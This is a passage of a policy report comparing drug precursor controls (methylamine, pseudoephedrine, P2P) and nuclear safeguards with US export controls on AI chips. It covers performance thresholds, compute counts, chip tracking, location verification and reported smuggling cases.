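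Higher prices would not have discouraged the buyers either. They paid about $210,000 for the six loads in the criminal case, and Simpson valued the methamphetamine that could be made from somewhat less methylamine at $3.2 billion. Even at a hundred times the price, the methylamine would have cost less than 1% of what the drugs were worth. A control on methylamine therefore has to stop drug makers from getting it, or at least from getting enough of it.

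The rules were strict enough in this case, since they required the inquiry that would have exposed both customers. But they left that inquiry to a company that earned money only if the sale went ahead, and the government did not find out for more than a year that the company had skipped it.

### What Mexico and the United States have done since

Mexico had no federal law on precursors until 1997, and Sumano González (2024), a historian at El Colegio de México, describes its legislation up to then as deficient and reactive. Much of the recent pressure for change came from Bloomberg's reporting on acetic anhydride, four months before its article about methylamine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that on the day the acetic anhydride story appeared, Avantor, a U.S. supplier, told its Mexican managers to stop making the chemical and destroy their stock. Mexico's attorney general opened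 a criminal investigation. Bloomberg's *Politics Could Imperil Probe of Narco Access to U.S. Chemicals* reported that by the following year, a feud between the Mexican and U.S. governments was threatening to hinder the investigation.

The 2023 reform was a more lasting response. Besides the new reporting duties, it set prison terms of 10 to 15 years for diverting chemicals to make synthetic drugs and 7 to 10 years for possessing them without a permit. The fine for diversion is only 10% of the income from it, a much smaller share than Taminco paid, so any deterrent comes from the prison terms. Vocero, a Mexican news site, reports that the health regulator and the navy intend to use the database to track chemicals in real time from the foreign port to the final user.

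The reform was partly aimed at methylamine. The Senado de la República's report on the bill, *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Salud y de Estudios Legislativos Segunda* (2023), lists it among the main precursors that reach Mexico by sea from Asia. American law does not apply to most Asian producers, so perfect compliance by every American company would not have affected this supply, and drug makers who lost an American supplier could have looked for one in Asia.

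In June 2026 the US threshold for methylamine was still one kilogram, as it was when Taminco made its sales. The main change since those sales was to the DEA's surveillance list, which is separate from the INCB's and covers everything on the two American lists, plus other chemicals and laboratory equipment. Amin says the DEA expanded the list in June 2023 and that a company can be fined up to $470,000 for supplying someone who uses the goods to make illegal drugs.

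American agents have also seized far larger quantities of chemicals than were in Taminco's missing drums. In one week of September 2025 they took more than 300 tonnes of two Chinese chemicals allegedly bound for the Sinaloa cartel, according to SDP Noticias' *Embajada de Estados Unidos reporta decomiso de 300 toneladas de precursores químicos*. Officials estimated that this was enough to make about 190,000 kilograms of methamphetamine. Neither chemical was on List I or List II, though one had been on the DEA's surveillance list since 1999. The cartels evidently had suppliers for unlisted chemicals too, so controlling methylamine alone could not have been enough.

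### Chemical weapons and the amount of innocent use

Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in ordinary products such as inks, pesticides and plastics. After Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, 15 governments met in Brussels in June 1985 to coordinate their export controls. They became the Australia Group, which now has 43 members, including the European Union, and a common list of about 90 chemicals. The group is not based on a treaty and closely resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2002 its members agreed to consult each other before approving a sale that another member had refused, and adopted a catch-all control for chemicals outside the list.

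The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a binding treaty. It bans chemical weapons and sorts chemicals into three schedules, largely by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

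Governments must declare plants that handle more than set quantities of these chemicals, and the treaty's organisation in The Hague sends inspectors. Countries add their own rules. In China, according to the compliance firm ChemRadar, companies need a special licence to produce chemicals in the second and third categories and official approval to build or expand a plant. Chemical weapons controls therefore combine export licences with inspection, as nuclear controls do, but they apply to large parts of an ordinary industry. This is feasible because a military-scale weapons programme needs tonnes of chemicals, so inspectors can concentrate on large plants.

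Drug rules also become less strict as innocent use increases, though less systematically. The 2023 reform tells Mexico's health ministry to weigh how important, necessary and varied a chemical's lawful uses are, and what regulating it would cost, before adding it to the list. Infobae's *Aseguran en el AIFA productos herbolarios con sulfato de pseudoefedrina* (2026) reports that since 30 March 2026 Mexico has banned the making, sale and import of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, except for research, health monitoring and toxicology. Patients with a blocked nose can take other medicines, but a similar ban on methylamine would force factories that have nothing to do with the drug trade to close or move.

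Precursor controls differ from the nuclear lists mainly in who decides whether a sale goes ahead. An official must approve the export of a centrifuge part, and the buyer's country must accept inspections. A company exporting methylamine from the United States decides for itself whether the customer is genuine. The DEA receives a declaration and can step in, but it doesn't have to approve the sale. Officials could hardly investigate every order for a chemical that industry uses by the tanker load, so they register the sellers and rely on them to check their customers.

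The price of the goods affects how well this works. Taminco earned about $35,000 from a load of nearly 17 tonnes, and sending someone to visit a customer in Mexico would have used up a noticeable part of that. A single advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and data centres order them by the thousand. Chip companies could therefore afford to investigate each large customer thoroughly, and officials could examine large orders individually because there would be few of them. But chip companies also lose far more than Taminco would have by turning a customer away, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

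## What happened to methamphetamine supply when precursors were controlled

Controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which methamphetamine makers relied on in the 1990s, closed many small American laboratories and more than once caused a serious shortage of the drug, but they did not permanently reduce its supply. They are better evidence than the Taminco case of what precursor controls achieve when officials enforce them, because Taminco shipped methylamine for years without checking its customers. The ephedrine and pseudoephedrine controls also took effect on known dates, and researchers have compared methamphetamine's price, its purity and the number of users in hospital before and after.

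### The shortage of 1995

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Congress had recently ended an exemption for distributors of products containing only ephedrine and allowed the DEA to revoke a company's registration without proving criminal intent.

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of the disruption to methamphetamine supply. Methamphetamine use had been rising, and the disruption was so large and sudden that they could be fairly confident it caused the sharp changes that followed.

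| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

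Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Judging by price alone, the shortage was over by the end of 1995, but purity and hospital admissions took up to another year to rebound.

In *It's hard to change a market*, the blogger Shostack quotes the study's conclusion that the success was due to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and may be hard for governments to repeat with cocaine and heroin, whose suppliers are less centralised. The DEA had to close only two companies, which together held most of the market.

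### What the other studies found

In studies from 2003 onwards, Cunningham and Liu examined each American control using interrupted time series. They estimated the trend before a control and checked whether it changed when the control took effect. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, brings together these results and those of other researchers.

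After the first American precursor law took effect in 1989, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35%. Federal rules on ephedrine products followed in 1995, and admissions fell by 48% in California, 52% in Nevada and 71% in Arizona before starting to rise again after six months. The first phase of a 1996 law had no measurable effect, possibly because large producers did not use the products it covered. The second phase, in 1997, cut admissions by 25% to 77% in the same three states, but admissions began to rise again after a year.

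Cunningham and Liu also checked for other explanations of the changes. After the 1995 rules, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 51%, while arrests for heroin, cocaine and marijuana stayed the same. If police had become less active, arrests for all four drugs should have fallen.

The 1995 results cover the same shortage that Dobkin and Nicosia studied. Both studies found that hospital admissions in California fell by roughly half, but Cunningham and Liu attribute the drop to the new rules, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute it to the closures. The two events were so close together that nobody can say how much the rules would have achieved alone. Giommoni and colleagues still count them as two separate successes.

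It is well established that the 1997 rules reduced methamphetamine arrests in California, but estimates of the size of the reduction differ widely. Cunningham and Liu estimated a fall of 60%, while Ponicki and colleagues estimated an initial fall of 17% and a further fall of about 21% after another year.

*A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin et al., 2011) found only ten studies good enough to include, covering 15 interventions. Two of the largest effects followed the closure of companies that were diverting chemicals. When a control had no effect, it was usually because drug makers had another source of precursors or dealers could import the finished drug.

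Giommoni and colleagues had 26 studies and 37 interventions to work with, and judged 14 of the interventions effective. Sorting them by target gives much the same picture as the earlier review:

| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade in precursors | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales, mostly in pharmacies | 25 | 7 |
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

This favours targeting large suppliers, although two closures are a small sample and both companies were unusually important to the market. The 14 successes also vary. Some halved hospital admissions, while others only reduced the number of laboratories police found.

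Giommoni and colleagues rate the risk of bias as reasonably low. Their main concern is that other events around the same time may have influenced the results, a risk they rate as high in seven of the 26 studies. They did not calculate an average effect because the controls and the measures differed too much. Twenty of the studies come from the United States, and Cunningham is the lead author of 11, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. The most recent control in the review dates from 2010, and no study looks closely at how strictly officials enforced the rules.

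### Fewer laboratories but no less of the drug

Between 2004 and 2006, many American states restricted pharmacy sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine. A study of 35 states found that the number of small laboratories seized by police fell by 36%, but it found no change in methamphetamine arrests, consumption or price.

Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. One estimate found that laboratory seizures there fell by 50%. The economists Cunningham (a different Cunningham), Finlay and Stoecker put the fall at 77% by comparing Mississippi with a statistical model of what would have happened without the law. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and concluded that the law was unlikely to change how much people used, because production could move out of the state.

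Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose study is in the Cardiff review, used differences in when states restricted pharmacy sales to estimate that the restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Dealers responded by importing more from Mexico. In areas near the border, imports rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85%. Prices rose by only 30% to 55% because imports offset most of the increase in costs.

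Controls in other countries had similar results. After Canada began to control precursors in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer for a time, apparently because Mexican producers filled the gap. The Czech Republic tightened its pharmacy rules in 2009 without reducing arrests or hospital cases. Researchers there suggest that organised groups took over the trade and bought precursors in neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

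Closing small laboratories still benefited the people who lived near them. But the large producers did not buy their ingredients in pharmacies, so pharmacy rules could not restrict them.

Controls in Mexico were more likely to affect those producers. In 2007 the Mexican authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that was diverting precursors. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35%. The effect on treatment lasted until 2008, but use in the United States had only partly recovered by 2014. The effect on use was unusually long for methamphetamine, where Giommoni and colleagues say effects typically lasted between four months and two years.

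Mexico banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by a further 15%, but researchers found no effect in the United States. Some producers may already have stopped depending on pseudoephedrine.

### From pseudoephedrine back to P2P

Methamphetamine makers have repeatedly changed ingredients in response to controls. In the 1970s they mainly used phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), according to DEA's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical* (2025). The United States placed P2P under strict control in 1980, so methamphetamine makers began producing it themselves. In 1988 Congress restricted several of the chemicals needed to make P2P, and producers switched to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. When governments restricted those in the 2000s, large producers went back to P2P.

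Precursor controls may have lowered the quality of methamphetamine at first. The drug comes in two mirror-image forms, one more potent than the other. After Mexico tightened its controls in 2005, American seizures of the more potent form fell by 62%. By 2023, however, the less potent form had almost disappeared from the samples that DEA chemists analysed.

DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* covers 706 samples that police seized in the United States that year. Their average purity was 95.5%, higher than before the 1995 shortage, and 98.4% of them were made from P2P. The agency warns that these samples do not represent all seizures. But its regional laboratories, which tested thousands more, found an average purity of 94.9% for crystalline methamphetamine, so the choice of samples probably had little effect on the average purity.

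Drug makers had produced the P2P from phenylacetic acid in between 74% and 82% of samples, depending on the region. Phenylacetic acid is on List I, so they were using a regulated chemical, not only ones that regulators had overlooked. An American listing has limited force against a producer in Mexico who can find a supplier in a third country.

Methamphetamine also became cheaper and more dangerous. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* reports that potent, low-cost Mexican methamphetamine replaced the domestic product during the 2010s and began to compete with cocaine. Use had declined in the mid-2000s as governments restricted precursors. But deaths from psychostimulants, the group of drugs that includes methamphetamine, rose by more than 250% between 2008 and 2015, according to *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and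 Costs*. National surveys showed use falling over much of this period, so it is unclear how much of the rise in deaths came from more users, stronger drugs or users the surveys missed. Neither trend suggests a shortage of methamphetamine.

Some drug makers also turned to chemicals that no list covered. The INCB first reported one of them, P2P methyl glycidic acid, in 2012. Governments added it to the UN's Table I in March 2024, the DEA proposed an American listing in October 2025, and the final rule appeared in April 2026. The American listing thus came 14 years after the first report and about two years after the UN listing. For earlier chemicals of this kind, the United States had taken between 20 months and more than three years to follow the UN.

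### Listing whole families of chemicals

Regulators have tried to catch up by listing chemicals together with closely related compounds. The UN's 2024 listing covers P2P methyl glycidic acid and certain named esters (compounds derived from the acid). The DEA's final *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical* (2026) covers all of the acid's esters, as well as its salts and isomers (compounds with the same atoms in a different arrangement). Unlike the methylamine rule, it has no minimum quantity, and it applies to mixtures of any concentration unless the DEA grants an exemption.

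Seizure reports show why the DEA chose such broad wording. One ester of the acid appeared in 2016 and another in 2023, years after the acid itself. The DEA had the same problem with a precursor of MDMA (ecstasy). It listed that precursor in 2021. *DEA proposes broadening control of MDMA precursor chemicals to include esters* reports that the agency was still trying to add the precursor's esters five years later.

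The P2P rule places almost no burden on legal trade. DEA found no industrial use for the acid other than making illegal drugs, and it identified only nine suppliers. Laboratories use small amounts for research, and the legal US production quota for P2P was 100 grams in 2024. Only three people or organisations commented on the proposal, and none opposed it.

Listing a whole family of chemicals would be much more burdensome if factories need them. If methylamine's relatives were added to List I with no minimum quantity, companies that make or trade in them would have List I duties for every sale, even of chemicals that illicit drug makers had never used. Regulators can reduce this burden by setting thresholds, but then smaller purchases escape attention. They can therefore list families most freely when the chemicals have no buyers except illicit drug makers. Suppliers of such chemicals lose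 little by switching from one to another, since they have no legal customers for them.

A broader list also doesn't cover a chemical from a different family. American agents could still seize unlisted Chinese chemicals in September 2025 because they believed they knew who would receive them.

### Whether ports could do what the lists cannot

If the chemicals keep changing, officials might do better to watch the places they pass through. Reports of P2P methyl glycidic acid are concentrated in a few countries. Between 2012 and July 2024, governments seized more than 98 tonnes of the acid and its sodium salt, according to the DEA. Governments named a country of origin for 103 incidents, and in 64 of those it was China. Most of the incidents took place in the Netherlands.

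These figures partly reflect where officials look, since a country with good customs inspectors will report more seizures. Still, if much of the trade passes through a few ports, officials could concentrate their inspections there. Mexico's 2023 reform, which limits where precursors can enter the country, should make this easier.

Customs officers need a reason to stop cargo. An unlisted chemical is a legal product, so they have no reason to stop it unless someone has information about the buyer. Port checks therefore work best alongside lists of controlled chemicals and police intelligence, and can't replace either.

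Drug makers can also replace seized chemicals by ordering more. Suppose, for illustration, that half of their supply of a chemical passes through one port, where inspectors catch 40% of it. The makers lose 20% of their total supply and can make up for it by ordering 25% more. The extra order would cost very little compared with the value of the drug, as the Taminco case showed.

They could also reroute shipments, as the Czech groups did when they began buying from neighbouring countries. The Cardiff review covers no port inspection programmes and no studies of fentanyl, another synthetic drug whose makers depend on imported chemicals. Inspecting ports is a reasonable idea, but the measured successes came from closing suppliers with a large share of the market, and governments cannot close a busy port as they can a company.

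### Why uranium is harder to replace

A country that cannot buy centrifuges may enrich uranium in another way or build a bomb from plutonium, as Iraq and Pakistan considered. But each alternative needs its own plant, specialist equipment and years of work. A methamphetamine maker can change ingredients or move a laboratory much faster. The price of methamphetamine returned to its earlier level four months after the DEA closed the two suppliers in 1995, while Iran spent about 12 years getting a centrifuge to run.

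The results for heroin and cocaine support this explanation. After the 1989 law restricted acetic anhydride, the US price of heroin rose by 93%, its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. A 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, which cocaine makers use, doubled the price of cocaine and cut reported past-year use by 32%. Neither price nor use had recovered much when the studies ended, five and eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that makers of these drugs have fewer substitutes than methamphetamine makers and cannot move production as easily.

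The reviewers are cautious about the cocaine results, which one drug researcher called "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated", and propose checking them against data from other countries that get their cocaine from South America. If the 2006 rule really disrupted production, cocaine should have become scarcer in those countries too. No published study of this kind has yet met the review's standards.

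Temporary shortages also do more good in drug control than in nuclear control. If hospital admissions halve for a year, many people avoid harm even if admissions later return to their old level. Delaying a bomb programme helps only if the government then abandons it, or other countries use the time to stop it or protect themselves. Precursor controls can therefore be worthwhile even when their effects are too brief to matter much against a weapons programme. But their record is weak evidence that a control will keep working once buyers can find a substitute.

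## Whether AI chips can be singled out, counted and traced

A drug maker who loses access to one precursor can often switch to another that no list covers. A buyer of AI chips has a similar option if export rules restrict the fastest chips and allow slightly slower ones. How well chip controls work therefore depends on where officials set the speed threshold. It also depends on whether they can track the controlled chips after the sale.

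### A speed limit for chips

American export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because multiplying and adding count as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many AI chips can do about twice as many calculations a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives them roughly the same rating at either length.

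Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, does about 330 trillion and has a TPP of 5,280. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800, while the RTX 4090's is 10% above it.

Under the first version of the rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its rating reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The data-speed requirement exempted gaming cards, which rarely work together in large numbers. But it also exempted the H800, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has a slower link to other chips.

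A year later the government rewrote the limits in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI. The new rule dropped the link test, so any chip rated 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also covered chips rated 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92.

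The density test covers small chips that have high performance for their size. A chip of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can make, has a density of 5.92 when its TPP is 4,800. Without the test, a designer could have replaced it with three chips a third of the size, each with a TPP of 1,600, and sold them freely. A lower band in the rule also covers some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips.

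| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | No fast link | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, has a rating just under 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, though it began granting licences that summer. The NSG's catch-all control can similarly require a licence for items that aren't on its control lists.

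A slower centrifuge is still on the trigger list, so a maker can't avoid controls by reducing its performance. That can work for supporting equipment such as inverters, which the dual-use list defines by performance. The problem is worse with chemicals, because an unlisted relative of a precursor can produce exactly the same drug. A chip just under the limit is at least a poorer product. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. But TPP ignores memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which helps a great deal in running a trained model.

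Regulators can also react to new chips much faster than they did to P2P methyl glycidic acid, which the United States took 14 years to list. Chip companies publish specifications to sell their products, and BIS took only about a year to close the gap that had allowed H800 exports.

If the limit is set too low, it also covers ordinary hardware, a problem American officials have met before. An earlier speed formula gave computers built from cheap, widely available processors the same rating as specially built high-end machines, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which replaced it. TPP separates AI chips from ordinary ones much better, but the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, shows that the gap is closing. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington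 research institute, notes that the 2023 rules required exporters to get permission for certain consumer graphics processors.

Gaming cards get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit will catch more of them. Raising the limit would exempt more gaming cards, but also some data-centre chips. CNAS expects pressure to lower the limit instead, because AI developers need less compute each year for a given capability. Officials may therefore have to choose between a limit that covers the chips they worry about and one that does not restrict ordinary trade. The current limit still allows a good deal of trade. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

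### Counting centrifuges and counting chips

Once officials have decided which machines to control, they can estimate what a given number of them could produce. For uranium, the usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of product. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.3%, a plant would take in 6,229 kilograms and discard 6,201. The value function V(x) is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed, so the separative work is

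27.8 × 1.758 + 6,201 × 5.771 − 6,229 × 4.885 ≈ 5,400 SWU.

An AI chip about as fast as an H100 can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of its peak speed, it does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year.

| | Uranium for one bomb | One large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Work required | 5,400 SWU | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
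| Work per machine | 5 SWU a year | 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year |
| Machine-years | About 1,100 | About 7,900 |
| Example | 1,100 centrifuges for a year | 32,000 chips for 90 days |

A plant with 1,100 centrifuges of this type could make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in about a year. If it started with a stock of reactor fuel enriched to 5%, it would need only about three and a half months. An inspector therefore has to know how much enriched uranium the country holds as well as how many machines it has.

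The chip count has a similar weakness, since a developer who starts from an existing model may need far less computation than one who starts from scratch. The count is also based on 40% utilisation, and a badly run data centre might achieve half that and need 64,000 chips. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers needs fewer chips. The centrifuge count is no more exact, because Iran's centrifuges ranged from 0.8 to 10 SWU a year. In both cases, the inspector needs to know which model of chip or centrifuge is in use.

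Counting centrifuges or AI chips shows the most their owner could do with them. Inspectors can find out what a centrifuge plant has done by sampling its uranium, but for a data centre they would need records of its calculations, or some way for the chips to report them.

The data centre is at least easier to find than an enrichment plant, because it uses far more power. Based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues and from Holdren, 32,000 chips would draw at least 40 megawatts, while a plant of modern centrifuges producing 5,400 SWU a year would draw only about 75 kilowatts.

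Export officials already measure quantities of chips in TPP. Companies applying for a licence must state the combined TPP of the chips they want to export, and BIS generally approves no more than the purchase order covers, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. The November 2026 rule on rented computing sets a limit of 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equal to about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete the training run above.

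### Missing chips and missing kilograms

Inspectors have to account for uranium more precisely than for chips. One kilogram of uranium is nearly a twenty-eighth of what a bomb requires, so inspectors try to account for every kilogram. A thief who took 28 chips from a cluster of 32,000 would have less than a thousandth of the cluster. The uranium for one bomb would also fill less than a litre and a half, whereas the full cluster would fill about 4,000 servers.

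Inspectors who aim to prevent large training runs can therefore tolerate losing track of a few machines, but not a steady percentage of them. Suppose an exporting country has sold three million chips abroad and knows where 99% of them are. The missing 1% is 30,000 chips, almost enough for the training run, even though 99% would be an excellent record for most goods. Stolen chips also keep working, so a patient buyer could collect them in small lots until newer chips made them obsolete.

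### Finding a chip after the sale

Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation and check a stock of it by weight, but they can do neither with chips. CNAS wrote in 2024 that exporters and American officials could not reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. It argued that this was why the United States applied its controls to whole countries, which also restricted many harmless buyers. People have proposed four remedies, and by December 2026 each existed in some partial form.

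The simplest way to trace chips is a register of serial numbers that records who owns each chip and where it should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group, recommends combining a central register with electronic location checks. A check might show that a chip is in Malaysia, but only a register would show whether it is supposed to be there. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times.

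The nearest thing in use is Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool that confirms the identity and location of chips in data centres. On 30 November Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This is a useful start, but Chinese companies alone had reportedly ordered over two million H200s for 2026.

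The second remedy is to require permission for resale. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to sell its advanced chips to another Malaysian company. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes an exception for American-owned companies that file reports.

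Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries had been among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He welcomed the rule but expected smugglers to move to other countries. He wants the government to be told about any purchase in the world worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the next administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally abolished it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule also removed a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance.

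Inspection, the third remedy, is the most familiar from nuclear safeguards. American officials visit foreign data centres, but they depend on the host government's cooperation, and no treaty obliges it to admit them. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it acts against fraud, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

An inspection shows only where the chips are on that day. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, points out that the American chip-tracking bill refers to "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors can come at short notice, which leaves less time to move anything. Nvidia also plans to inspect its customers after delivery, but TechRadar reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties. A seller that inspects its own customers has the same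 conflict of interest as Taminco.

### What a location check can prove

The fourth remedy is to use the chip to help establish its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 kilometres from the server, where *c* is 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within a hundredth of a second, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

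A quick reply can therefore clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow one proves little, because a poor connection also causes delay. A chip that does not reply might be in China, broken or in storage. Officials can use such cases only to decide where to look, which is why CSET recommends combining timed messages with physical inspections. It found this combination more robust than the alternatives and thought the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It also warned that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

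One shortcoming is that the chip's owner has physical access to it. CNAS says the security features on commercial chips do not usually protect against a well-funded attacker with such access, and would need to be much stronger. Uranium's weight and radioactivity, by contrast, are physical properties that software cannot change.

The industry's account of whether chips can be tracked has also changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's claim that Nvidia staff had told him they could of course track chips. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The claim is still believable, because less than three weeks later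 Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers.

That tool is weaker than the one the advocates have in mind. It is a program on the customer's own servers that sends basic information about the machines to a service run by Nvidia, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. There is no positioning device in the chip and no remote off switch. The tool works for customers who want to show they have obeyed the rules.

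The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among audits, timed messages and other methods of checking. According to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. A year seems realistic, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that exporters could introduce in about that time.

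Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip in a Singapore server could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection looks weaker now that Nvidia's tool covers 100,000 chips, though occasional checks are easier than constant ones. The second is sound, because a location check can show that a chip has not been smuggled into China but not who is using it.

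### The scale of smuggling

CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips are being diverted to buyers who were not supposed to have them, in China among other places, but says the exact volume is unknown. Reported cases vary widely in size. CNAS mentions one in which 2,400 chips went to China through Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report of a single shipment worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report of more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million that reached Russia in six months.

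If those 8,000 chips were as fast as the ones in the calculation above, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them about a year. A single case of this size therefore leaves the buyer with a useful data centre but well behind the leading developers, although several cases together could matter much more.

American authorities hid tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Tracking shipments can expose a smuggling route, but it provides no information about chips that have already been delivered.

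The Department of Justice (2026) reports that between President Trump's return to office and November 2026, the government charged seventeen people in six investigations, which it says involve billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of an NBC report, describes a March 2026 case in which prosecutors accused three people of illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China. Some of the defendants in these cases may be acquitted. Even so, six investigations in under two years is much more enforcement than the methylamine trade has seen, with perhaps one prosecution in ten years.

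### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to find out what happened to a large order. The Khaleej Times reports that Megaspeed's business filings show assets of $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue went from nothing to $294 million in the same year.

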